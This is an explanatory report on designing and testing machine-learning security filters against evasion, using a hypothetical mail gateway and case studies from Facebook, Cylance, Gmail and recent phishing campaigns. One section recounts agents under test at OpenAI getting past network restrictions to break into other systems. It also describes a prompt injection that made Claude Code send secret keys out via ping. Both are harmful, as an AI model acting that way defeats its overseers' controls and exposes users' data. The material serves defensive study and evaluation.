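Because the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, it may also issue a false guarantee. *LipNeXt* reports that this typically happens less than 0.1% of the time, but describes even this rate as too high for critical security uses. In other respects, the guarantees can be cautious. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that a smoothed intrusion detector withstood transfer attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because only the transfer-attack rate excluded inputs that the detector got wrong without an attack.

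The guarantee covers only small changes, and someone sending malware has no need to keep changes small. The gateway's team therefore rejects smoothing.

### After the model

A second check helps most if it uses different evidence from the first. A sandbox runs a file on an isolated machine and records what it does. Adding harmless text to a malicious program doesn't change this behaviour, so a sandbox can stop an attacker who has fooled the model. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes models that combine such records with features of the file itself. These models helped Microsoft protect customers from a new ransomware program within 14 minutes.

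If a sandbox took two minutes per file, checking all 1,000,000 daily attachments would keep about 1,400 machines busy day and night. Checking only the 5% that contained programs or scripts would take about 70 machines, but an attacker could look for a way to hide code from the step that selects those files. Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and behave harmlessly there.

Marshall and colleagues recommend comparing the results of several models and raising an alert when they differ widely, especially for inputs from one user or a small group. At the gateway, a high score from a monotonic model and a low one from the ordinary model would suggest padding. Adding models can also create new weaknesses. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* found that vulnerabilities in the deployed systems it examined often came from the code that combined the models' outputs. If one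 model failed to stop an invalid input, the next might process an input it was not designed to handle.

Human review is useful for files the model is unsure about. Incer and colleagues cite an earlier detector that caught 72% of malware alone and 89% when it could refer a small number of files to an analyst. But reviewers' time is limited, and an attacker whose file gets a confident "harmless" label can avoid review. In Herzog and colleagues' experiments, analysts labelled the apps that the detector was least sure about. When attackers altered their apps until the apps no longer qualified for review, the unrestricted detector's F1 score fell from 36.7 to 30.3.

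Delaying an action gives other checks time to work. For example, the gateway could hold attachments from unfamiliar senders for an hour. The delay hinders attackers who rely on speed, but it also holds up urgent documents from new customers and does not affect an attacker who already has a good sending history.

Mistakes are less harmful when the action can be reversed. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) describes how the blogging site Tumblr hid posts that its software flagged as adult content but left them visible to their owners. A site that can restore a post can use a stricter filter than one that deletes it. Reversal is less useful against malware, because removing an attachment from a mailbox does not repair a computer that has already run it.

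A safe fallback limits the damage when the system cannot tell whether an input is safe. For example, the gateway could quarantine the original document and send the recipient pictures of its pages, so that no code from the document reaches the recipient's computer. But staff could not edit a spreadsheet delivered this way, and a picture can still show a fraudulent invoice. An attacker could also trigger the fallback by sending thousands of doubtful files, so the team needs to know how much use of the fallback the business can tolerate.

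### Whether to trust the model at all

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that the security of AI agents should never depend solely on a model. Agents are AI systems that use tools such as web browsers and command lines. The paper recommends that designers treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software checks each action the model requests against a written policy and blocks any action the policy forbids, regardless of why the model requested it.

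In one attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, hidden instructions in a file told the agent to read secret keys and send them to an attacker with the network command "ping". Many other network commands needed a person's approval, but ping did not. A rule restricting where any command could send data would have stopped the leak even though the model had followed the hidden instructions.

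The main argument for this approach is that attackers have repeatedly beaten defences inside models, first in image recognition and then in language models. Engineers can also inspect a written policy and make it stricter without allowing anything it used to forbid, whereas retraining a model may make it allow things it used to block.

One objection is that capable agents will find ways around the rules. In an incident at OpenAI, agents being tested used a shared software service to get past network restrictions and break into other systems. The paper attributes this to gaps in enforcement, because the service could make requests that the agents could not. The objection is weak for a malware classifier, which only produces a score.

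A more serious difficulty is that some classifiers do tasks for which there is no other check. A rule can stop attachments from running code outside a sandbox, but no simple rule can identify every fraudulent invoice, which is why the company needs a model. A car may have only its camera to read a temporary speed limit. The paper acknowledges that formal policies cannot express ideas such as "harmful", which depend on context. A second model is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes fool both.

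Treating the model as untrusted is therefore the better starting point when a rule can limit the harm from a wrong label, although the paper acknowledges that a more robust model would reduce reliance on the other defences. When no rule can limit the harm, safety depends on the model's robustness, which the image results show is still limited. The organisation may then have to restrict what the model decides or accept the risk in writing.

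### The gateway's choice

The gateway's team can address much of the problem with rules. The gateway blocks unused file types, keeps scores out of email headers and suspends outside attachments to a mailbox after blocking several. It also sends files that contain programs or scripts to a sandbox and converts doubtful documents to images before delivering them.

The team then adds a monotonic model beside the existing one and blocks a file if either model flags it. Together they may block at most 0.08% of clean files, so the team allows 0.05% for the existing model and 0.03% for the new one, or about 500 and 300 files a day. This means raising the existing model's threshold, so it will miss some ordinary malware it used to catch. Besides stopping padded files, the new model has to make up for that loss so that the gateway still meets its separate requirement to detect 98% of ordinary malware.

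## Testing the requirement before release and after changes

The gateway's team chose its measures to bring the attack success rate down from 60% to 10% or less, and now has to find out whether they do. The test has five steps:

1. **Fix the attacker.** Testers copy the goal, knowledge, access, permitted changes and query budget from the requirement, and do not adjust them after seeing results.
2. **Build attacks of increasing strength.** For the gateway, these start with unaltered malware and padded files. Next come searches that use up to 500 pass-or-block answers, and transfer attacks from a surrogate model. The last attacks are those of the fully informed attacker.
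3. **Attack the model alone.** This is faster than testing the whole gateway and helps to locate weaknesses.
4. **Attack the whole system.** Testers use a copy of the gateway that includes the unpacking code, the sandbox and the rule that suspends attachments. A simulated clock lets them fit four weeks of attempts into less time.
5. **Record the result against the limit.** The record gives the attack success rate, the false-alarm rate, the versions of the model and the attack tools, and anything the testers left out.

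*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations of defences for AI agents omit the false-alarm rate. It points out that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

### Security evaluation curves

Testing at a single attack strength does not show how a classifier will perform under a slightly stronger attack. A security evaluation curve plots the classifier's performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli recommend using these curves to compare classifiers, because the classifier that is more accurate without an attack may lose accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger.

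Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for detectors of malicious PDF files in their 2013 study. They collected 500 malicious and 500 benign files, trained the detectors on half of them and tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The researchers fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5%, let the attacker add up to 50 keywords, and measured how many malicious files each detector missed.

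An attacker who knew the model could almost always evade a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, usually "/Linearized". Nonlinear support vector machines were somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust.

The neural networks' curve was misleading, however, because it reflected a weakness in the attack. The networks' scores barely changed across large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added the term that pulls files towards known legitimate ones, the attack could leave these flat regions and evaded the networks far more often.

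Each test set had only about 250 benign files, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% amounts to roughly one file. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a much larger modern comparison, tested 30 detectors of Windows malware against attacks ranging from a few altered bytes to megabytes of added content. Most of the deep networks did well only on data from the time they were trained. Detectors using expert-designed features performed better against both attacks and newer malware.

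Ponte and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it. This makes detectors easy to rank but can hide a failure at the attack strength that matters to a particular team. The gateway's requirement doesn't limit the size of an edit, so its curve should show attack success against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising steeply at 500 attempts, one missed account review could put the gateway over its limit.

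### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

The flat scores in the PDF experiment are an example of gradient masking, in which a model gives an attacker no useful gradient even though inputs that fool it still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. Four of the seven, tested without additional adversarial training, had 0% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training did not rely on masking, and a model trained that way kept 47% accuracy.

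Some of the defences cleaned up an image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally to get the model's output, but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. Because cleaning changes an image only slightly, this gradient was accurate enough to guide an attack over many steps. They attacked defences that altered images at random by averaging the gradient over many random alterations.

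Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 published defences they studied, although almost all had already undergone such tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations.

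The gateway's testers could easily make the same mistake. Its new monotonic model should block padded files by design, so testing it with 300 of them would produce an excellent result and reveal very little. An attacker who knew about the model would instead disguise the suspicious commands or look for features whose values fall when content is added, so an adaptive test has to try both.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is no longer entirely true. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack published defences for image classifiers. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code. A preprint of the same study (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had reported a best result of 21% on the original code.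 In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised methods for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. A team should therefore expect attackers to have such agents, and can use them in its own tests.

Better attacks have not made robustness easy to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They consider language models even harder to evaluate, partly because "harmful output" has no exact definition and companies update their models without announcing it. A malware gateway avoids the definition problem because testers can check whether a delivered file still does its damage. Unannounced updates are a problem for any team that buys its model.

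### Signs of a faulty test

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add more:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Allowing larger changes does not increase success | The search gets stuck |
| Success stays below 100% with unlimited changes | The attack or the test equipment is broken |
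| An attacker who sees only outputs does better than one who knows the model | The model masks its gradient |
| A single step works better than many small ones | The many-step search gets stuck |
| Random changes succeed where a guided search failed | The search is following a useless signal |
| Doubling the number of steps increases success | The testers stopped too early |
| The attack also fails on an undefended model | The attack does not work at all |

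The test with unlimited changes is a good check on the equipment. With no limit, an attacker could replace the malware with a harmless file, so if the copy of the gateway blocks that file too, something other than the model's robustness is stopping the attacks.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), models that read marks on ballots were so confident that their gradients were rounded to zero. On one model, the attack's success did not rise steadily with the size of the permitted change. Using a different loss function solved the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) attributed the apparent robustness of one image-compression defence to gradient masking.

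A test can show none of these signs and still be inadequate. The 2019 checklist warns that some useless defences would probably pass every check on it.

Testers can also understate the risk when they combine results. Suppose one attack gets 6% of files past the gateway and another gets 7%. Each is within the 10% limit, but if they work on different files, an attacker who tries both succeeds with 13%. Testers should therefore count a file as a successful evasion if any attack got it past the gateway within the total budget.

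### How many files to test

Suppose the testers attack 300 malicious files, with up to 500 attempts on each, and none gets through. If the true success rate were p and the trials were independent, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. More generally, when no trial succeeds, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Each trial must allow the full budget of attempts on one file, because the requirement limits success over the whole budget.

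The gateway's limit is 10%, so the team could support it with far fewer files. Twenty-nine files with no evasions would be enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. But a gateway with a true evasion rate of 5%, well within the limit, would pass this test only 23% of the time. With 300 files, the team can accept up to 21 evasions and still have an upper bound below 10%, and the same gateway would pass about 95% of the time.

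The larger test could take 150,000 attempts. If each involved two minutes in the sandbox, 70 machines would need about three days. The actual time should be shorter, because the models will block many files before they reach the sandbox.

These calculations assume that the files are independent. If the 300 files came from only ten families of malware, and all the files in a family behaved alike, the testers would effectively have only ten trials. With no evasions, the upper bound would then be about 26%.

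More importantly, the bound covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A real attacker can choose the attack that works best, including one the team didn't think of. The 2019 checklist gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker would search for it. The gateway's report should therefore read "below 1% for these attacks" and list them.

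### Automated tools, red teams and outside assessors

A red team is a group that simulates an attacker to find weaknesses. It may attack any part of the system, whereas an automated tool runs the attacks its users have set up. Outside assessors may use both, and they do not answer to the team that built the system.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
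| Automated tools | How often known attacks succeed, and whether a new version is worse than the last | That the system resists attacks the tool does not include |
| Red team | That a way in exists, perhaps through several parts of the system | A reliable success rate, or safety if the team finds nothing |
| Outside assessment | Whether people with no stake in the release get the same results | More than their access, time and skill allow |

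Automated tools suit the 300-file test because they can repeat it exactly, but the choice of tool can change the result considerably. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, because of details such as the number of restarts. A team that used the weaker version could greatly overestimate its model's robustness, so testers should first try their tool on a model they know is vulnerable.

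Tools that automatically judge whether an attack succeeded also need checking. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) used a language model to judge attacks on other language models, and it was right 92% of the time. The paper also recommends repeating tests, because many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. For the gateway, testers can run each delivered file on an isolated computer to confirm that it still does damage.

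A red team is more likely to notice the contractor's mailbox, or an analyst who releases quarantined files without checking them closely. Rando and colleagues observe that automated attacks have outperformed people against classifiers, but people have still found the worst cases against language models. The gateway's team should therefore leave most of the search for evasive files to software and ask its red team to look for unexpected routes.

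Outsiders have often found weaknesses that developers missed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed over 50 defences published at leading conferences. The paper predicts fewer such re-evaluations for language models because they take so much computing power and time. An assessor who can only send emails to the gateway can simulate the mailbox attacker but not the fully informed one, so the contract should give the assessor access to the model, the threshold and the logs. The contract should also specify the limit, because ETSI's document on assessing conformity was unfinished in January 2026.

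### What reopens the threat model

Test results apply to one version of the system and one description of the attacker. The gateway's team will review both by 1 June 2027, but several events should prompt an earlier review:

| Event | What the team should check |
|---|---|
| Retraining or a new threshold | Whether old attacks work again, and whether false alarms are still below the ceiling |
| A new input source, such as files shared in chat | Who controls the files, and whether every check applies to them |
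| A newly exposed score | Whether attackers can now measure the effect of each change |
| A published attack | What it requires, and how cheaply somebody could copy it |
| An incident | Whether the attacker did something the threat model leaves out |

Retraining deserves particular care because it is routine and usually makes a detector better at catching current malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) followed a detector designed for regular updates through five monthly rounds. Without special defences, the detector failed against every attack by attackers who knew the model and could alter its input features directly. It also failed against 13% of attacks by attackers who edited real programs and saw only the detector's scores.

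Li and colleagues reduced these rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, but each reduction required a different kind of training, and neither kind protected against the other attack. The 100% figure may overstate the danger, since some of the altered features might not correspond to any working program. Even so, the gateway's team should repeat its tests with both attackers after each retraining, because good results against one are little evidence of good results against the other.

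The attack on real programs uses the model's score to choose each edit, so it would not work as published against a gateway that reveals only whether a file arrived. If a software update started writing scores in email headers, the team would have to add this attack to its tests.

### What to log and how to handle reports

An evasion leaves a delivered file, so a log that covers only blocked files would miss it. For every attachment, the gateway should record:

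- the time, sender and recipient
- a fingerprint of the file, from which analysts can find identical copies, and its feature values
- the versions of the models and the threshold
- each model's score and each check's decision
- any later release or removal, and who ordered it

The logs should go back well beyond four weeks, because the mailbox attacker may take that long. A series of similar blocked files followed by a delivered one is a strong sign of probing. The logs need restricted access because they contain personal data and the scores an attacker would like to see.

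Random checks will find few evasions. If the gateway just meets its limit, about 28 of the roughly 998,000 attachments it delivers each day are malicious. An analyst who examined 1,000 delivered files a day at random would find a malicious one about every five weeks. Examining files that resemble recently blocked ones, or that employees report, is more productive.

When somebody reports a harmful file, analysts first remove every copy from the mailboxes, which the requirement gives them an hour to do, and find out who opened it. They then run the file through the version of the gateway that delivered it. To see whether the sender's changes mattered, they can remove the apparent padding or disguise and test the file again. The result determines what to do next:

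| Finding | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway delivers the file even without the changes | Probably an ordinary miss | Add it to the training data and check the 98% detection rate |
| The gateway blocks the file without the changes | Evasion | Add the method to the tests and estimate its success rate |
| The attacker had access or made changes that the team had ruled out | The threat model is wrong | Revise it, then the requirement |
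| A check flagged the file but the gateway delivered it | Software or staff error | Fix the fault as in any other system |

The gateway can meet its requirement and still let some evasions through. With 100 attempts a day and a 10% limit, the team should expect about ten successes a day, so it needs to decide which to investigate first. The model's score is a poor guide. An evasion is more urgent if anyone can copy the trick than if it took an expert a month, and if the file reached the payroll office rather than an unused mailbox.

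After a fix, testers should try variations of the evasion technique as well as the reported file, to avoid doubts like those CERT/CC had about Cylance's patch.

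## Evidence from deployed spam, phishing and malware filters

Published accounts of deployed filters contain plenty of evidence that people try to evade them, but much less evidence about whether the designers had considered evasion beforehand and whether doing so helped. A filter can do well against constant attacks for reasons unrelated to a threat model.

### Facebook's four layers against spam

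Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. The post has to get past four layers, each of which asks a different question:

1. **Automation.** Is a script or bot performing the action? This layer stops attackers who query the system many times in a short period.
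2. **Access.** Did the account get permission to post legitimately? Most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by posting unusually fast?
4. **Application.** Does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The content classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. The same post may also get different responses, because a separate part of the system decides whether to ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait. The layers also share information, so if an account looks suspicious but not enough for the second layer to block it, the third can allow it fewer actions.

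This design exploits the fact that a single spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post far more than ordinary users do, which makes their behaviour stand out. A spammer who posted rarely and carefully imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it acceptable for the third layer to miss such people, since few spammers would find the effort worthwhile. The same reasoning would not suit a company's mail gateway, where an attacker may need to deliver only one file.

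According to the case study, bots and scripts attack Facebook constantly. The study describes a design built around attackers' needs but gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops, so it does not show how well such a design works. It also does not explain whether engineers planned the layers in advance or added them after attacks.

### A month of phishing pages

To find out whether real attackers use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. So few results could mean that attacks were rare, or that few victims noticed and reported them.

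They then examined the records of a security company's phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers, which check features such as a page's logo and input forms. It blocks or allows a page when the classification has high confidence. When the classification is uncertain, it refers the page to an analyst, whose answer also helps improve the system.

In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174. Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. Two of them looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded were simply unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The 100 pages used these tactics:

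| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Overlaying or repeating forms or images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

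The counts total 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. The most common tactics prevent software from reading the company's name correctly, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None of them requires calculating a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers had probably relied on low-effort methods and educated guesses, but acknowledged that they could not prove how any particular page was made.

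The sample is good evidence that phishers alter pages in simple ways and that this can confuse a commercial detector. It can't show how often evasion succeeds, because it contains only pages the detector could not classify confidently. Any phishing page that the detector confidently labelled harmless would be missing from the 9,174, whether the attack was sophisticated or simple. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have overlooked changes too faint to see. Some pages may not involve deliberate evasion, since a blurry logo might be a bad copy.

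The sample also doesn't show that threat modelling helped. Referring uncertain pages to analysts did bring these 100 to their attention, but the case study presents the referrals as a way to improve the model and doesn't state whether the designers had evasion in mind.

### Whether altered pages still deceive people

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. If the changes that fool the detector made visitors suspicious, the attack would be less serious than its success rate suggests.

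*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) tested whether phishing pages that had evaded machine-learning detectors also deceive people, in two studies with 470 participants. Participants tended to overlook the visual alterations, so such pages are a threat to people too. Participants who visited a brand's website more often were worse at telling whether a page imitating it was genuine.

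Participants were more prepared for phishing than people usually are when they come across it, which probably made the altered pages look less dangerous than they are. The researchers also left out web addresses, which a careful visitor might use as a clue, and this probably had the opposite effect. The results are most useful for writing the "permitted changes" part of a threat model, where a team should not exclude a visible alteration just because its own engineers would notice it.

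Researchers have also evaded detectors in commercial use, including Proofpoint's, which leaked its scores because of a design decision.

### What time and expertise achieved

The 2021 phishing competition shows more clearly what a determined attacker can do, because the organisers recorded every submission. Contestants could see each detector's estimate of the probability that a page was phishing, and had to get it below 0.1 without changing how the page looked.

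The timing shows how much the contestants learned from each other. The third-place contestant made a first submission on day 5 and had beaten every detector on every page by day 12. From then on, everyone could see on the leader board that this was possible and how many queries it had taken. The two teams that placed higher made their first submissions on day 31. The runners-up finished on day 41, and seven hours later the winners submitted nine pages that got past all seven detectors.

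The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, considered building a surrogate model but decided it would take too many queries, so they relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of the winners' account of when they started, but think neither of the top two teams would have succeeded with so few queries if the third-placed contestant had not gone first. A threat model that assumes each attacker works alone may therefore overestimate how long a later attack will take.

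A 2020 malware competition comes closer to testing whether designing for evasion helps. In the first round, contestants submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and respond within five seconds. In the second round, other contestants could see the detectors' scores and alter 50 malicious programs in any way that kept them working.

The winning detector combined signatures of known malware with a learned model and an extra layer designed to handle attackers who probe the system repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the second round. Yet the winning attackers got all 50 malicious programs past every detector, including this one, by hiding each one inside another program. They said that known, simple techniques had been enough.

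The 77% is an average over attackers of varying skill, so it is a poor guide to how the detector would perform against the best of them. The competition also did not test the detector without its extra layer, a comparison that would have shown how much anticipating the attackers had helped.

### The Cylance bypass from both sides

Skylight Cyber chose Cylance's antivirus product because it was publicly available and Cylance was a leading company in the field. The researchers described themselves as "not AI experts", but they could study the product at leisure because it ran on the customer's own computer, and its detailed log recorded each file's score. They soon found a way to score as many files as they liked.

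The researchers considered two ways to evade Cylance's malware detector. The first was to make malware resemble a program on Cylance's list of exceptions, but this would have meant matching thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. The second was to find a few influential features that were easy to change, and text strings were suitable. Adding the strings to the end of a file worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on most of the larger sample, although the researchers had expected this method to be too naive to work. They also ran altered programs on computers protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped the programs.

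By its own account, Cylance fixed the problem within days. It defended its approach in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, saying that machine learning "remains the most effective tool in combatting malware" and that its sixth generation of models let it adapt quickly. There was also a dispute about Skylight Cyber's conduct. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) pointed out that the researchers had not told Cylance before publishing, though most of their colleagues would have, and questioned how much this had damaged their credibility. That criticism may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the bypass worked, and Cylance's own tests found that it succeeded half the time.

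The team would probably have found the weakness at the design stage if they had asked how far someone could lower a file's risk score just by adding content that the program never uses. They could have answered this with a simple experiment, adding text from popular harmless programs to known malware and scoring the files again. For every exception that engineers make after a false alarm, a related question is who else could imitate the exempted program. Asking what customers could learn from their copy of the product would have drawn attention to the log, though hiding the scores would only have made the weakness harder to find.

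These questions are easy to think of in hindsight, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone at Cylance had asked them. But it was possible to ask them at the time. Microsoft had added its first monotonic model, whose verdict harmless additions cannot change, to its own antivirus service in late 2018, more than six months before Skylight Cyber's announcement.

CERT/CC advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with publicly available attack tools. Those tools might have missed this trick, since many were written for images. The advice to keep signatures and rules is more relevant, because the altered programs did not go through a second check.

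Skylight Cyber and CERT/CC describe what researchers did, and neither reports that criminals had used the method. The case is strong evidence of a weakness in a widely sold product but weaker evidence about attacks in the field.

### A Gmail component built to resist manipulation

Spammers and scammers try to evade Google's text classifiers with look-alike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing (Google, 2023). To resist this manipulation, Google's researchers developed RETVec, which converts words into numbers that a classifier can use. RETVec is part of Gmail's spam filter, and its designers have published results.

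Ordinary converters look up words, or fragments of words, in a fixed table. A misspelt word may be missing from the table, or may break into fragments that have little to do with the original. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe a method that needs no table:

1. RETVec takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one as 24 binary digits, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 values. This works for any character in any language.
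2. A small neural network, with about 230,000 adjustable values, turns these into 256 numbers.
3. During training, the network sees pairs of versions of the same word, most of them with typing errors, and learns to give both versions similar numbers.

As a result, a classifier should treat "fundlng" much like "funding". The training covered words from 157 languages and 22 kinds of error, including inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped characters.

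In laboratory tests on four text datasets, classifiers using RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the next best converter. The advantage grew when the text contained errors. With errors in 20% of the words, RETVec was up to 15% more resilient than other converters. It was also over 10% less susceptible to character-level attacks.

Google then replaced the old converter in Gmail's spam classifier. It reports that the spam detection rate improved by 38% over the baseline, false positives fell by 19.4%, and the model used 83% less of Google's specialised computing hardware. Improving all three is unusual because measures against evasion often reduce accuracy or require more computing power.

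The 38% is hard to interpret because Google does not give the original detection rate. If the rate itself rose by 38%, it was at most about 72% before, since 1.38 × 72.5% is already 100%. That would be surprisingly low for Gmail's protection as a whole, though it is possible for one classifier among several. The figure also covers spam in general, and Google did not report separate results for messages with manipulated text, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition of ordinary spam.

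RETVec also addresses only some of the tactics Google lists. It helps when spammers disguise suspicious words, but not when they add innocent ones. The word "puppy" in the padded phishing emails that Barracuda found is spelt correctly, so RETVec would represent it correctly, and its effect on the result would depend on the classifier.

Of the cases here, RETVec is the best evidence that designing a component to resist evasion can improve a working filter. But RETVec replaced part of an existing filter, and Google's engineers chose what it should resist after years of watching spammers, which is easier than predicting attacks on a new system. The published accounts also contain no written threat model whose effect anyone could assess.

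### Simple tricks in 2025 and 2026

Apruzzese and colleagues gathered their evidence by 2022, before criminals could easily use a chatbot to write a convincing email. Even so, much of what defenders have seen since then resembles earlier attacks.

One phishing campaign split words such as "funding" with invisible characters to evade filters. Microsoft explains that these characters had become popular in AI security research as a way to hide instructions from human readers but not from language models. The phishers used them only against filters, and Microsoft (2021) had already recorded a steady rise in emails that used other invisible characters in the same way. According to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026), the campaign almost stopped at weekends, and investigators connect it with an earlier one that used a marketing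 platform's AI features to write to people applying for small-business loans. The senders seem to have combined AI-written text with an older evasion technique.

The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* states that the campaign failed. That is mostly right, since Microsoft's other layers flagged over 99% of the messages. But if the layers missed just under 1% of the 2.37 million messages sent on the busiest day, more than 20,000 could have got through. The high detection rate supports using several layers that rely on different evidence. It does not show whether Microsoft's engineers designed those layers with this kind of attack in mind.

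Other data suggest the same. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier. Most began with generic, low-effort messages. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up fake websites. The kits' evasion methods had changed little over the years, and 284 of the kits (22%) had none. Like the 2022 sample, both sources cover only what defenders found, so they may under-represent the cleverest attackers.

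Some attackers keep malicious content from reaching the classifier. *PhishLumos* (2025) used phishing addresses that analysts at Japan's national incident response team had checked by hand between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners often failed to retrieve the phishing content. Some pages may have gone offline before they were scanned, but phishing sites also commonly show scanners a harmless page and show the real one only to victims. In that case, the model may correctly label the page it receives, and making it more robust would not help.

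### Whether AI now automates evasion

In September 2025 Microsoft reported that it had detected and blocked a phishing campaign that probably used AI to disguise its code. The code was inside an image file and padded with business vocabulary to hide its purpose. An AI system assessed that a person was unlikely to have written it from scratch, because it was long, complicated and of little practical use.

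Several phishing kits now include AI features. Varonis describes SpamGPT, which combines an AI writing assistant with tools for testing whether emails arrive. Abnormal AI describes InboxPrime AI, which checks drafts for common spam-filter triggers, such as suspicious links, and suggests corrections.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* that a kit called TheMailer tests emails against spam filters and has a chatbot rewrite the blocked ones until they get through. This is much the same search as the mailbox attacker's, except that a language model chooses the changes. The kit costs $6,000, or $60 per campaign over 100 campaigns. Udinmwen gives no success rate, and the victim's filters may still block an email that passes the ones the kit tests against.

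*New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) gives some evidence of the scale on which criminals use such services. It describes Athena StealthRoute, which has six AI tools. Five produce phishing emails and related material, and the sixth writes harmless-looking pages to show to security scanners. Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages with the service's distinctive links at around 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October 2026. That is an average of 39 per organisation, far below the volume of the invisible-character campaign. The count does not show how many messages involved the AI tools or reached an inbox.

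Larger claims rest on weaker evidence. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) attributes a roughly fifteenfold rise in attacks largely to AI, which the service uses to write a different message for each victim. But the report summarises another news story, and a rise in attacks does not show that each one is better at getting past filters. Microsoft's review of the first quarter of 2026 mentioned EvilTokens as an early sign of a new technique that was not yet as widespread as the main trends. Automation can also increase volume without much AI. In the second quarter, Microsoft (2026) saw one automated campaign reach more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

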